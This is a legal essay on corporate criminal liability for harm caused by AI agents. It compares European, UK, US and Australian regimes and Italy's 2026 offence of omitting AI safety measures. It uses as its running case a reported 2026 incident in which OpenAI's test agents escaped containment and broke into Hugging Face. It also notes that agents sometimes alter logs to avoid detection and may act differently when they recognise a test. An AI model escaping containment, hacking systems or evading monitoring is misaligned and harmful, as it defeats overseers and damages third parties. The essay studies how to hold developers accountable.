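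The UK's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* requires no predicate offence, so no individual needs to be guilty of a crime. An organization is guilty if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. The way senior management organized the activities must be a substantial element of the breach, and senior managers' conduct is considered together. If a hospital let an AI agent adjust drug doses without any limits and a patient died, a prosecutor could build the case around how the hospital had set up the work. Whether the AI agent had acted intentionally would be irrelevant. The Act is the best existing criminal model for harm by AI agents, but it covers only deaths, and a gross breach is a demanding standard.

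European data protection law goes further, though its penalties are administrative. Berlin's data protection authority fined the housing company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A Berlin court stopped the case because German law required a link to an offence by an individual. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that requirement. An authority can fine the company directly as the controller, meaning the organization that decides why and how to process personal data. The managers need not have taken part in the breach or known about it.

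The Court also rejected strict liability. The company must have committed the breach intentionally or negligently, although it is enough that it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. The Court still referred to people, describing companies as answerable for breaches by managers and by anyone else acting in the course of their business and on their behalf. This may matter little in practice, because the duty belongs to the controller and the breach consists of the unlawful processing, so an authority can establish it without first finding a human who did wrong. For example, the authority would have a strong case against a careless company whose AI agent copied customers' medical records without a legal basis. The ruling interprets only the EU's data protection regulation, so it does not extend to hacking or fraud in general.

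A case against an American bank can start differently, with a failure in its anti-money-laundering programme. Federal law requires banks to maintain such a programme, including internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. As Slabe notes, wilful failure to maintain an adequate programme is a federal crime, and it was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone laundered money.

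The offence does require wilfulness, so somebody at the bank must normally have known about the duty and the failure to meet it. Respondeat superior then attributes that state of mind to the bank. A law could similarly require AI companies to maintain a programme for containing their agents and punish wilful failure to do so. The prosecutor would then look for an employee who knew that the containment was inadequate, who would be much easier to find than one who intended a hack. Italy's 2026 offence of omitting AI safety measures also starts from missing precautions.

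### Slabe's proposed offence

Slabe models his offence on section 199 but replaces the human fraud with harm by an AI system. The prosecutor would have to prove that the conduct of an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant company developed and deployed the system. The prosecutor would not have to prove any knowledge or intent on the system's part. Deployment would include internal use as well as public release. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

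Including internal use matters because a law limited to products on sale would not have covered the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Slabe considers his offence compatible with American legal tradition. He cites *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court ruled against senior officers convicted of violations at their companies. Officers could be liable without committing the violations or knowing about them, but could escape liability by showing that they had been powerless to prevent them. Both cases concerned food or drug safety, and neither underlying offence required a guilty mind, which makes the cases closer to AI harm than bribery cases are. But the defendants were individuals and the penalties were small, so the cases offer only limited support for a serious offence aimed at companies.

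The proposal leaves the threshold to the legislature, but a monetary threshold alone would not be enough. Suppose the bed manufacturer's AI agent wins a contract by offering a lower price, and a rival loses £5 million in sales. The loss is large, but it results from ordinary competition. Section 199 separates wrongful losses from legitimate ones by requiring fraud. Without a predicate offence, the law would need a list of protected interests, such as life, health, property and the security of computer systems.

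The level is also difficult to set. The cost of the Hugging Face break-in is hard to estimate, and the $100 million commitment Hugging Face's chief executive requested was a negotiating demand, not a measure of damage. A high threshold would limit the offence to disasters, while a low one could turn routine software errors into criminal cases. Legislators would also have to decide whether to add up small losses, for example if an AI agent overcharged a million customers by £1 each. Any threshold based on harm would exclude near misses, so OpenAI would not yet have committed the offence when its agents first reached the internet in May.

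Open-weight models pose another problem because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone can then download, modify and run. This would presumably count as public release, so the developer could face prosecution whenever any copy caused enough harm, even if a stranger had removed the safeguards. The developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies, so a court would have to judge the tests and safeguards used before release, and perhaps whether releasing the model was reasonable at all. That last question is sensible for a very dangerous model. For other models, a legislature might prefer to end the developer's liability when someone else makes substantial changes.

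The requirement that the defendant both developed and deployed the system works badly when several companies are involved. If the bed manufacturer bought its AI agent rather than developing it, the offence, read literally, would not apply to the manufacturer, even though it gave the agent access to its bank account and set no spending limit. The developer would meet both conditions by releasing the agent to the public, even if it warned every customer to set a limit. This is the wrong result, because the manufacturer made the worse mistake.

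Changing "and" to "or" would cover the manufacturer, but it would also make every company in a long supply chain a potential defendant. One company may train a model, a second adapt it, a third build it into an agent and a fourth put the agent to work. The best solution is probably to judge each company by the precautions within its own control. That would be consistent with organizational fault and would let the developer rely on a clear warning and the manufacturer on sensible payment limits.

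### Attribution as an alternative

Another solution is to keep the existing crimes and treat the AI agent's actions as the company's own. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Mihailis Diamantis (2020) draws on the extended mind thesis from philosophy, which holds that a tool that sufficiently helps a person think, such as an address file or a calculator, can be part of that person's mind. Diamantis argues that the law must sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. On a broad version of this view, the agents' plan to get into Hugging Face could count as OpenAI's own plan, and OpenAI would then have the intention that the hacking laws require.

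*Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) concerns only acts. The law holds companies responsible for what employees do because companies control their employees and benefit from their work. Liability for things within a company's control encourages it to prevent harm, and it is fair for a company that takes the benefits to be liable for the harms too. Diamantis argues that both reasons apply equally to algorithms, and that an algorithm's act should count as the company's if the company substantially controls the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. Evidence of control includes designing, monitoring, modifying or overriding the algorithm, and being able to switch it off.

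Diamantis requires both control and benefit because either condition alone is too broad. A social media company controls its platform, but it should not answer for users' crimes there that bring it no profit. People who use a search engine benefit from it but do not control it. Diamantis applies the test to a self-driving Uber car that struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Uber showed every sign of control and expected to profit from the technology, so the car's driving would count as Uber's. Prosecutors had decided not to charge the company.

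This test handles open-weight models better than Slabe's offence does. A developer that has published its model can no longer monitor the copies or switch them off, so a court would have less reason to treat their acts as the developer's. The test is still hard to apply to supply chains. Diamantis concedes that several companies may share control of one algorithm, and that deciding what counts as "substantial" would be expensive and unpredictable. He accepts these drawbacks because companies could rearrange their contracts to get around a more precise rule.

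Slabe calls Diamantis's proposal elegant but raises three objections. The first is that respondeat superior ignores the company's structure, culture and precautions. That is a fair criticism of the doctrine in general, but it doesn't apply to the 2021 version of the proposal, which attributes only the act to the company. Diamantis agrees that respondeat superior is a poor test of fault and wants courts to combine his rule with a better one. He mentions tests based on a company's ethos or on industry norms, and a test of organizational fault would work just as well.

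Slabe also objects that an AI system has no state of mind. Diamantis would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, but Slabe doubts that prosecutors could often prove such a pattern, because investigating AI systems is complex and expensive. The 2026 incidents weaken that doubt, because hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and other companies' agents behaved similarly. Testing the company's precautions under Slabe's own offence would require much the same investigation, although the company would have to produce the evidence. The harder problem is inferring the company's intent from the pattern. Hundreds of agents trying to break out is good evidence that they were pursuing a goal, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI intended a break-in, since it had tried to keep them inside the test environment.

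Slabe's remaining objection is that attribution forces prosecutors to fit an AI system's conduct to the elements of a human crime, whereas under his offence they would only have to prove harm and a connection to the company's system. This is the best argument for a new offence. But existing crimes already define which harms are wrongful, and his threshold would have to define them again. Attribution would also apply to every existing crime at once, and Diamantis thinks judges could adopt it without waiting for legislation, since judges developed respondeat superior. Extending criminal liability through the courts would give companies less warning than a statute, however, so avoiding the wait for legislation is a greater advantage in civil cases.

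Combined with a test of organizational fault, Diamantis's rule would be close to Slabe's offence. Both would combine an act by the AI system with fault in the company's organization. The main difference is whether the act must match an existing crime. That requirement would be a small obstacle for hacking, where unauthorized access is easy to define, but a greater one for fraud, where dishonesty is what makes the act a crime.

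Gervais and Nay start from a broader theory of intent. They argue that courts infer intent from conduct and have never simply reported what was in somebody's mind. Courts use these findings for practical purposes, such as deciding whether a contract is binding, how much blame someone deserves or whether a stricter duty applies. They conclude that a court should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular rule. The court would consider how autonomous and opaque the system was, how persistently it pursued its goal, how risky the setting was and whether the system's design encouraged people to rely on it. The same conduct might count as intentional in a negligence or contract case but not in a criminal one.

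To test persistence, they asked an AI agent to build a web server with a login system and repeatedly sabotaged its work with missing software, file errors and other faults. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. This result has some legal relevance because courts treat persistence as evidence of purpose, but the task was lawful and the setting artificial. The experiment shows that an agent can keep working towards a goal, which the Hugging Face agents demonstrated far more dramatically, but not that an agent understands that an action is forbidden.

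In criminal law, Gervais and Nay look to the people and companies that chose to deploy the AI system. They do not attribute a guilty mind to the system itself, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. A developer that releases a powerful agent into a high-risk setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless, even if nobody foresaw the exact harm. Deliberately avoiding tests that would reveal the danger could count as knowledge. They also suggest carefully drafted endangerment offences, which would punish creating an unjustifiable risk before any harm occurs. Even so, they would keep criminal law as a last resort.

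Their approach would cover the near misses that Slabe's threshold excludes. But recklessness requires someone to be aware of the risk, so it is hard to establish when one team knows about the escape, another knows about the server and nobody connects the two. An endangerment offence based on the company's own negligence would avoid this problem, but it would also be a form of organizational fault.

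### The Hugging Face facts under each trigger

The table applies the published facts of the Hugging Face break-in to each trigger, assuming that each country would have jurisdiction. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

| Trigger | Human element it keeps | Where the Hugging Face facts stop |
|---|---|---|
| Section 199, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* | An associated person who commits fraud and intends a benefit | Immediately: hacking is not on the list, and an AI agent is not a person |
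| Articles 5 and 8, Italian Decree 231 | A person linked to the company who commits a listed crime, even if unidentified | Hacking is on the list, but there is no evidence that a human intended the break-in |
| Article 102, Swiss Criminal Code, general rule | A complete crime by someone whom poor organization makes impossible to identify | No known human crime to attribute |
| Article 102, rule for listed offences | A complete listed crime by some person | Hacking is not on the list, and there is no known human crime |
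| Section 130, German Administrative Offences Act | A manager who failed to supervise, and usually an intentional act if the breach is a crime of intent | Poor supervision is arguable, but an intentional breach is missing |
| UK corporate manslaughter | Senior managers' organization of the work | Nobody died |
| EU data protection fines after *Deutsche Wohnen* | People acting for the company, though no individual offender need be found | Unclear: depends on personal data, OpenAI's role as controller and its negligence |
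| US anti-money-laundering programme offence | Someone whose wilful failure counts as the bank's | The duty applies to financial institutions, not AI tests |
| Slabe's offence | None in the trigger; the company's precautions decide the defence | Goes on to the defence if the harm exceeds the threshold |
| Diamantis's control and benefit test | None for the act; fault needs a separate test | The act is probably OpenAI's, but intent remains in dispute |
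| Gervais and Nay's recklessness approach | Someone who knew of the risk and disregarded it | Depends on what staff understood before the tests resumed, and on a crime for which recklessness is enough |

Of the existing laws, data protection law is the most realistic route to a penalty. The agents used login credentials for 14 user accounts, and credentials that relate to identifiable people can be personal data. OpenAI could argue that it was not the controller because it never decided to collect or use the credentials. An authority could reply that OpenAI set the agents' goals, gave them their tools and ran them for its own research. The Court of Justice did not have to consider that issue in *Deutsche Wohnen*, where the company itself had chosen to store the tenants' data.

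## What counts as deficient organization, and who must prove it

If a legislature adopts a trigger that an AI agent can satisfy, the court must still decide whether the company was badly organized. In the bribery example, both sides may agree that the bed manufacturer had an anti-bribery policy and that its sales agent paid a bribe anyway. They are likely to disagree about whether the policy was good enough, whether anyone followed it, and whether a better one would have stopped the bribe. The outcome often depends on which side has to prove these points.

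### Four versions of the standard

Italy's Decree 231 goes into the most detail, and its requirements depend on the offender's rank. If a junior employee committed the crime, article 7 makes the company liable when poor direction or supervision made the crime possible. The company escapes liability if it had already adopted and effectively applied an organizational model suitable for preventing crimes of that kind. Article 6 covers directors and other senior people, and its requirements are stricter because these people can often override a company's controls. As Costa explains, the company also needs a supervisory body that has independent powers and did its job properly. The offender must also have evaded the model by fraud.

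A suitable model identifies the activities in which crimes could occur and sets procedures for making decisions and handling money. It also requires staff to keep the supervisory body informed and sets penalties for anyone who breaks the rules. The bed manufacturer might list hospital sales as a bribery risk, require two signatures for cash withdrawals and have its accountants report unusual commissions. To apply the model effectively, the company must check it periodically and correct any weakness it finds. This is demanding for an AI company, whose systems may gain new abilities several times a year.

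Costa complains that the decree gives judges no objective test of suitability and leaves the question to their discretion. Nocerino explains in *Ancora in tema di responsabilità da reato dell'ente* that the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, ruled in 2022 that organizational fault is an element of the offence and the lack of an organizational model is only evidence of that fault. An AI developer that contained its agents well would therefore not be liable merely because it had no written organizational model.

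The British provisions are much shorter. Section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010* refers only to "adequate procedures" designed to prevent bribery. For fraud, section 199 refers to the procedures that could reasonably be expected in all the circumstances at the time of the fraud, and a company may argue that it was reasonable to have none. The official guidance on both offences uses the same six principles: commitment from senior managers, risk assessment, procedures in proportion to the risk, due diligence, communication and training, and monitoring and review. The Home Office warns in its fraud guidance that even a company that follows the guidance strictly may fall short if it has not addressed the particular risks of its business. It adds that a company will rarely be able to justify having done no risk assessment.

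In the United States, good organization is generally no defence under respondeat superior, but it can reduce the fine. The federal Sentencing Guidelines describe an effective compliance and ethics programme, which includes senior oversight, training, monitoring, a safe way for staff to report concerns, and a proper response to any crime discovered. Such a programme can take three points off a company's culpability score. From the usual starting score of five, this lowers the fine range from 1–2 times the base amount to 0.4–0.8 times. A company normally loses the reduction if it unreasonably delayed reporting the crime or if its top managers took part.

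Australia's corporate culture rule is the vaguest. No case has applied it through trial to judgment in about 25 years, which O'Sullivan, in *An Analysis and Critique of the Failure to Prevent Model*, blames on this vagueness. Even if a prosecutor proves that a company had a bad culture, it is unclear whether that amounts to negligence, recklessness or intention.

O'Sullivan prefers Systems Intentionality, a theory by the Australian legal scholar Elise Bant, under which a court infers what a company intended from the systems it chose to run. The casino operator Crown, for example, combined customers' deposits in its records and kept its business units apart, which made money laundering much harder to spot. Perhaps no individual at Crown knew enough to be guilty. But outsiders had repeatedly warned the company, so on Bant's theory a court could find that Crown itself knew what its system would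 do. The theory gives courts something more concrete to examine than culture. It works best when a company keeps running a system despite warnings, and is much less convincing for a single failure that nobody had warned about.

### Who has to prove it

Under the British failure-to-prevent offences, the company must prove its defence on the balance of probabilities. If the jury thinks the procedures were as likely to be adequate as not, the company is guilty. Ashworth notes that section 7 has no designated fault element for the prosecution to prove, so the company's burden covers virtually the whole question of blame. In an Australian case based on corporate culture, by contrast, the prosecution must prove the bad culture beyond reasonable doubt.

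In Italy, the prosecution bears most of the burden of proof when the offender is senior. The Court of Cassation moved it there in a case about the construction company Impregilo, although article 6 excuses the company only "if it proves" the required facts, which appears to put the burden on the company.

In February and March 2003, Impregilo's chairman and chief executive told the stock market that a subsidiary in liquidation would roughly break even and could repay its debts. The liquidator's estimates contradicted this. Staff had prepared figures for the announcements, but the two men changed them before publication. Impregilo had an organizational model, but it was brief and largely copied from the guidelines of Confindustria, the main employers' association. Its supervisory body was a single employee.

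A Milan judge acquitted Impregilo in 2009, and an appeal court agreed. The Court of Cassation overturned the acquittal in 2013. It considered the one-person supervisory body not independent enough, and did not accept that altering a press release was a fraudulent evasion of the company's controls. The appeal court acquitted the company again in 2014. A different section of the Court of Cassation upheld that acquittal in a judgment published in June 2022, more than 19 years after the announcements.

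The 2022 judgment held that article 6 does not reverse the burden of proof, so the prosecution must identify the facts that show organizational fault. This is hard to reconcile with the article's wording, but the Italian constitution presumes defendants innocent, and the penalties under Decree 231 are effectively criminal punishment. A working group at the Ministry of Justice has since proposed making organizational fault an express element of the offence, according to *Osservatorio 231* (2026), a review of developments under the decree by the consultancy Protiviti.

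| Standard | What the court examines | Who must prove it | What the finding decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bribery and fraud offences | Adequate or reasonable procedures | The company, on the balance of probabilities | Guilt |
| Italian Decree 231, senior offender | Suitable model, supervision, fraudulent evasion | The company, on the wording of article 6; the prosecution must show organizational fault after *Impregilo* | Liability |
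| Italian Decree 231, junior offender | Direction and supervision | The prosecution | Liability |
| US Sentencing Guidelines | Effective compliance and ethics programme | In practice, the company | Size of the fine |
| Australian corporate culture rule | Culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence | The prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | The company's guilty mind |
| UK corporate manslaughter | Gross breach in how senior managers organized the work | The prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | Guilt |

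The burden of proof matters more in AI cases than in ordinary bribery cases. A bribe leaves evidence outside the company, such as the recipient's bank records. When an AI agent breaks out of a test, most of the evidence about how the company organized the test is in its own logs, internal alerts and staff messages. California says it received little useful material from OpenAI even after issuing subpoenas. Withholding evidence hurts a company's case if it has to prove its own defence, whereas gaps in the record help the company if the prosecution has to prove fault.

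However, a company may have lost a log innocently, and a criminal conviction is a serious consequence for failing to prove that one was careful. A fairer rule for criminal cases would require the company to produce evidence of its precautions, and the prosecution would then have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. The court would get the records, and the company would still have the benefit of any reasonable doubt. Legislators would also need to impose a duty to keep logs, since otherwise a company could benefit from recording very little. Putting the full burden of proof on the company is easier to justify for administrative penalties, which carry less condemnation.

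### Judging a system after it has failed

By the time a company relies on its prevention system as a defence in court, the system has failed at least once. Hindsight makes the missing precaution look obvious. If a court treats the failure itself as proof that the system was inadequate, the defence can never succeed and the company is in effect strictly liable.

*R v Skansen Interiors* (2018), the first contested case under section 7, shows that this risk is real. Skansen was a London office refurbishment firm with about 30 employees. Its managing director paid bribes of £10,000 to a project manager at a client to win contracts worth about £6 million. A new chief executive discovered the bribes, stopped a further payment of £29,000 and reported them to the authorities. The company argued that a small firm working from one open-plan office did not need elaborate procedures. It said that its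 contracts prohibited bribery, that several people had to approve payments, and that its staff did not need a policy to tell them bribery was wrong. But it had no specific anti-bribery policy and no compliance officer at the time, and the jury convicted it.

Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot tell from the verdict which precaution would have been enough. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 thought any judge would surely tell a jury to take the surrounding circumstances into account. O'Sullivan reports that the *Skansen* jury received no such direction. The case is therefore a poor guide to what a small company must do, although it suggests that general honesty and ordinary financial controls may not satisfy a jury.

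O'Sullivan goes further and argues that English judges assess procedures by their results. The evidence comes mostly from deferred prosecution agreements, settlements in which charges are suspended while the company pays, reforms and cooperates. The companies in these cases were not contesting their liability, so the judges had no reason to define "adequate" precisely. The judges also identified defects that existed before anyone discovered the bribery and that they could have criticized without knowing the outcome. Standard Bank had anti-bribery policies, but they were unclear and the bank had not properly explained them to the staff who handled a suspicious $6 million payment in Tanzania. At Airbus, senior employees, including some with compliance duties, deliberately bypassed the controls.

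A better approach is for the court to judge the company as of a fixed date. Section 199 does this by referring to procedures at the time of the fraud. The US Sentencing Guidelines provide that failing to prevent an offence does not necessarily mean that the compliance programme was ineffective. In Italy, *Mancata procedimentalizzazione e colpa di organizzazione* (Morgante, 2026) discusses a November 2025 decision in which the Court of Cassation held that creating a precautionary rule after the event amounts to imposing strict liability. A defendant must be able to predict the legal consequences of its conduct.

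A court can fault an AI developer for relying on a single barrier to contain an agent, even if the agent escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. Developers will often raise the unknown flaw as a defense, and a court should accept that they could not have repaired it. But security engineers have long known that complex software contains undiscovered flaws, so a court does not need hindsight to conclude that the developer should have considered what would happen if the barrier failed.

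### Whether better organization would have prevented the harm

A company can have a serious weakness that made no difference to the harm. Suppose the bed manufacturer never trained its staff about bribery, but the agent was an experienced lawyer who knew the rules. The lack of training would not have caused the bribe. The British offences require no causal link, so this question does not arise under them.

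Italy's Court of Cassation took the opposite view in *Impregilo*. The prosecution must identify a precaution that the company neglected and that was meant to prevent crimes of the same kind. The crime must result from the danger that the precaution addressed. The court must also ask whether the crime would have happened even with the precaution, in which case the company is not at fault.

The Court decided the case on this reasoning. It accepted that Impregilo's one-person supervisory body was a weakness, but found that a larger, more independent one would not have stopped two directors who secretly and suddenly agreed to change a press release. The body's job was to check that the organizational model worked, and it had no power to approve each management decision in advance. The Court also found that the directors had evaded the model fraudulently, because they had deceived the company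 and betrayed its trust.

Such a strict causal test could protect badly organized companies if the offender was determined enough. The Italian working group proposes relaxing it, so that a company would be liable if the lack of a suitable model, or the failure to apply one, caused or facilitated the crime. The group would also drop the requirement of fraudulent evasion. A company could avoid liability if the crime was unforeseeable or unavoidable, but would still forfeit any profit from it.

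Causation may be easier to prove for AI agents than for human offenders, because a developer can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times, with and without a safeguard. OpenAI ran comparisons of this kind after the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody can rerun a salesperson's decision to pay a bribe to see whether an extra approval step would have prevented it. The experiments on models are not conclusive, since a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, and the developer usually controls the equipment. A court could address the developer's control by giving an independent expert access to the model.

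Fraudulent evasion would be a bad defence in AI cases. A director who deceives the company may have chosen to commit the crime, contrary to company policy. An AI agent that alters logs to avoid detection may also be evading the company's controls, but companies now know that agents sometimes do this, so evasion is one of the main risks the controls must address.

### What an AI developer would have to do

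The legal standards translate fairly directly into duties for a developer. It would need to assess the risks before internal use, because the 2026 break-ins happened during training and testing. The assessment should be written and dated, which would help a court avoid hindsight by showing what the company expected beforehand. Someone outside the team that wants to run the test should review it. It should cover what the agent can do, which systems it could reach and how it is likely to react to the task. The difficulty of a task can add to the risk, as OpenAI's agents kept trying to get around tasks that no model had ever solved. The developer should repeat the assessment when it changes the model or the test environment.

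Containment should not depend on a single barrier, and staff should test it before the agent starts. In the simplest example, Anthropic's unsealed test environments, an engineer could have found the mistake by trying to reach the public internet from inside each one.

For monitoring, speed matters as much as accuracy. Agents can work continuously and in large numbers, so a weekly log review may come days after the damage. An alert must reach a person who understands it and has the authority to stop the run without the research team's consent. Italy's supervisory body is not enough, because it oversees the prevention system and does not intervene in individual decisions. A developer would also need someone on duty with the power to switch the agents off.

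After an incident, the company should preserve the records, warn anyone at risk and find out what happened before it resumes the test. A complete explanation may not always be possible, but whoever approves the restart should at least know which questions remain open and why the new precautions would contain the agents even if the investigators were wrong.

A deployer needs less extensive procedures, following the British principle that procedures should be in proportion to the risk. The bed manufacturer could not realistically examine how a model was trained, but it could limit what its AI agent may spend, require a manager's approval for unusual payments and regularly check the agent's messages to customers. A small company that gives an AI agent unrestricted access to its bank account would still struggle to defend itself.

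### AI safety laws as a benchmark

Recent AI laws already require some of these precautions, so a court need not invent them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most useful for break-ins that begin inside a laboratory. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how it responds to critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Illinois SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

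The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers risk assessment, safeguards, responsibility within the company and reporting of serious incidents, and its list of risks includes cyberattacks and loss of control. A court can learn more about what a careful developer does from the code than from the state laws.

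These sources have two gaps. First, SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in came nowhere near that level, so a court could not simply treat it as a breach of the statute, though it could still expect a company to use similar methods for smaller risks. Second, the company largely writes its own framework, so a cautious company that makes detailed promises is easier to convict than a careless one that promises little, unless the court also applies an outside standard.

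Legislators could treat compliance with these rules as a full defence, as evidence or as a minimum requirement. Italian workplace safety law takes an intermediate approach. Under a 2008 decree, courts presume that an organizational model meets the legal requirements if it follows certain recognized standards, including the international standard ISO 45001. De Nicola and Mancuso (2021) describe an interpretation under which certification excuses the company outright, or at least makes the prosecution prove that the company was at fault, but they see problems with it.

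The Court of Cassation addressed the issue in ruling 30039 of 2025, which concerned a worker's death on a site. According to Regione Emilia-Romagna's *Base dati sulle sentenze della Cassazione Penale*, a team there had been moving large, heavy steel pipes and was collecting its equipment. The lower courts convicted several people and the companies involved. The companies had certified safety systems, but the judges considered their organizational models too general.

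According to Protiviti's summary, the Court quashed the companies' convictions and ordered a new hearing. Certification does not automatically excuse a company, but the prosecution can overcome the presumption only by fully proving that the system was inadequate in substance. The Court also held that an organizational model need not contain every operational detail, because risk assessments and working instructions cover those details. ART-ER's *Sentenza Cass.Pen.IV n.30039/2025* shows that the guilt of seven individuals became final in the same judgment, so individual negligence did not settle whether the companies were badly organized.

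A similar presumption for AI companies would be premature. Workplace safety standards draw on decades of accidents and come with established outside inspections. AI safety frameworks are new and mostly written by the companies themselves, and the first audits required by Illinois are still more than a year away. Even an established certification can mislead. Airbus held one for the design of its anti-bribery programme while employees were bypassing the programme's controls. Italian legislators have been cautious too. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee deleted a plan to give certified fashion companies the Decree 231 defence.

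For now, AI safety rules should serve as a minimum. If a company broke a rule designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court should treat the breach as strong evidence of organizational fault. Following the rules should count in the company's favour, but the prosecution could still show that it ignored a danger it knew about. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, failing to follow applicable industry practice or government standards similarly weighs against a company's compliance programme.

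Industry practice should not set the upper limit on the care the law requires. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Radios were not yet customary on tugs, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same may be true of AI developers, several of which had break-ins within a single year.

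### OpenAI's decision to restart its tests

OpenAI's restart of its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026 is a good case for applying the standard, because the company had received several warnings by then. The assumptions here are that the published facts are accurate and that a law with a suitable trigger applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

The prosecution would argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. Its staff had already seen agents get online, move through the network and take over a server, yet the tests resumed while the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board. No effective rule required someone with full knowledge of the earlier incidents to approve the restart. OpenAI also recommended that its customers use a second model to review risky actions, so that precaution was already available.

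OpenAI could answer that its system had worked in important respects. Its monitoring caught the scanning in June, and the company made repairs before the restart, so the agents had to find a different flaw. OpenAI could add that it measured the models' hacking ability partly to improve safety, and that the measurement required weaker safeguards. It could also argue that better-informed leaders might have ordered the same repairs and restarted on the same day.

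The need to measure hacking ability explains the missing filters, but it is a much weaker reason for not using a reviewing model. Such a model could have let the agents attack the test targets and stopped them when they tried to reach anything else. OpenAI later found that a reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous steps, which is good evidence on causation. The company might still show that it could not have run such a model at the necessary scale in July, but the published facts do not settle whether it could.

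OpenAI should not benefit from its leaders' ignorance. O'Sullivan warns that English judges tend to assess a company's culture by what its senior people knew, so a company that keeps information in separate teams may appear less blameworthy. Under a proper test of organizational fault, OpenAI's failure to combine the warnings would be central to the prosecution's case.

If the company bears the burden of proof, as in Britain, OpenAI would probably lose unless it could produce a sound assessment from before the restart. The case would be closer under the Italian approach, because prosecutors would have to show that a specific missing precaution would have prevented the break-in. They would need the messages and risk assessments from 5 to 7 July, which OpenAI holds. The case over the first escape in May would be weaker under either approach, because OpenAI had fewer warnings then.

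## Italy's 2026 offence of omitting AI safety measures

Since 30 September 2026, it has been a crime in Italy to omit safety measures for certain AI systems and thereby put people in danger. If the person responsible acted in a company's interest or to its advantage, the company can also be liable under Decree 231. This liability does not require treating the software as an offender.

In September 2025, the Italian Parliament told the government to write such rules. Ministers approved a draft on 10 June 2026 and a revised version on 4 August. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), a legal news report, the official gazette published the final version on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160/2026. Much of the decree governs police use of AI, including facial recognition. The offence of omitting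 safety measures is in article 437-bis of the Criminal Code, and article 25-vicies of Decree 231 extends liability for it to companies.

### What article 437-bis punishes

Suppose the bed manufacturer develops a motorized bed whose AI system turns immobile patients to prevent pressure sores. An engineer warns that the bed could trap a patient against the rail. The head of development accepts that risk and leaves out the sensor that would stop the motor, because adding it would delay the launch by three months. At one of the first hospitals to use the bed, a nurse frees a trapped patient just in time. The patient is unhurt, but the head of development may have committed the new offence.

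The offence can be committed at any stage from design and training to production, sale and professional use. According to the government's explanatory report to the June draft, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the drafters listed so many stages to cover everyone who has safety duties under the EU's AI Act, including developers, importers, distributors and deployers.

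The offence applies only to high-risk AI systems. The Criminal Code does not define this term, so Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, takes the definition from article 6 of the AI Act. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside assessment before sale. Many medical devices meet this test, and the turning bed is assumed to be one of them. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is on the Act's list, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, policing and border control. Listed systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights are excluded, unless they profile people.

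Rinaldini stresses that the high-risk label depends on the system and its use, not on the company's industry. Software that the bed manufacturer uses to rank job applicants is probably high-risk, although a bad ranking is unlikely to endanger anyone's life. The AI agent that negotiates with hospitals is probably not high-risk, so article 437-bis would not apply to it even if it repeatedly paid bribes.

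The offence requires that the accused left out either technical measures suitable for preventing malfunctions and alterations of the system, or the necessary human oversight. The missing sensor is a technical measure. Oversight might be missing if nobody is assigned to answer an alarm.

The omission must also cause a concrete danger to someone's life or physical safety, to public safety or to the security of the state. A missing document or a late risk assessment is not enough unless it causes such a danger. But the prosecutor need not prove any injury, so the offence covers near misses, which Slabe's proposed offence would exclude.

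Finally, the accused must have acted with intent or gross negligence. The head of development knew about the danger and accepted it, which may amount to intent under Italian law. If the engineer's warning had gone unread for months, the case would involve negligence, and the court would have to decide whether it was gross.

The explanatory report gives proportionality as the reason for requiring gross negligence. AI changes quickly, and national, European and international technical standards exist side by side. The drafters did not want every departure from a standard to be a crime, so they limited the offence to glaring failures of care. They took the idea from a 2017 law on medical liability. The comparison is imperfect because the medical law protects doctors who follow recognized guidelines, and developers of high-risk AI do not yet have equivalent guidelines.

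Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI*, an article on the June draft, predicts that judges will draw on medical cases to decide how serious the negligence was. Relevant factors would include the accused's role, how thoroughly the system had been tested and how new the technology was. A company that only uses a system might satisfy its duty by requiring its supplier to provide certificates and prompt notice of incidents.

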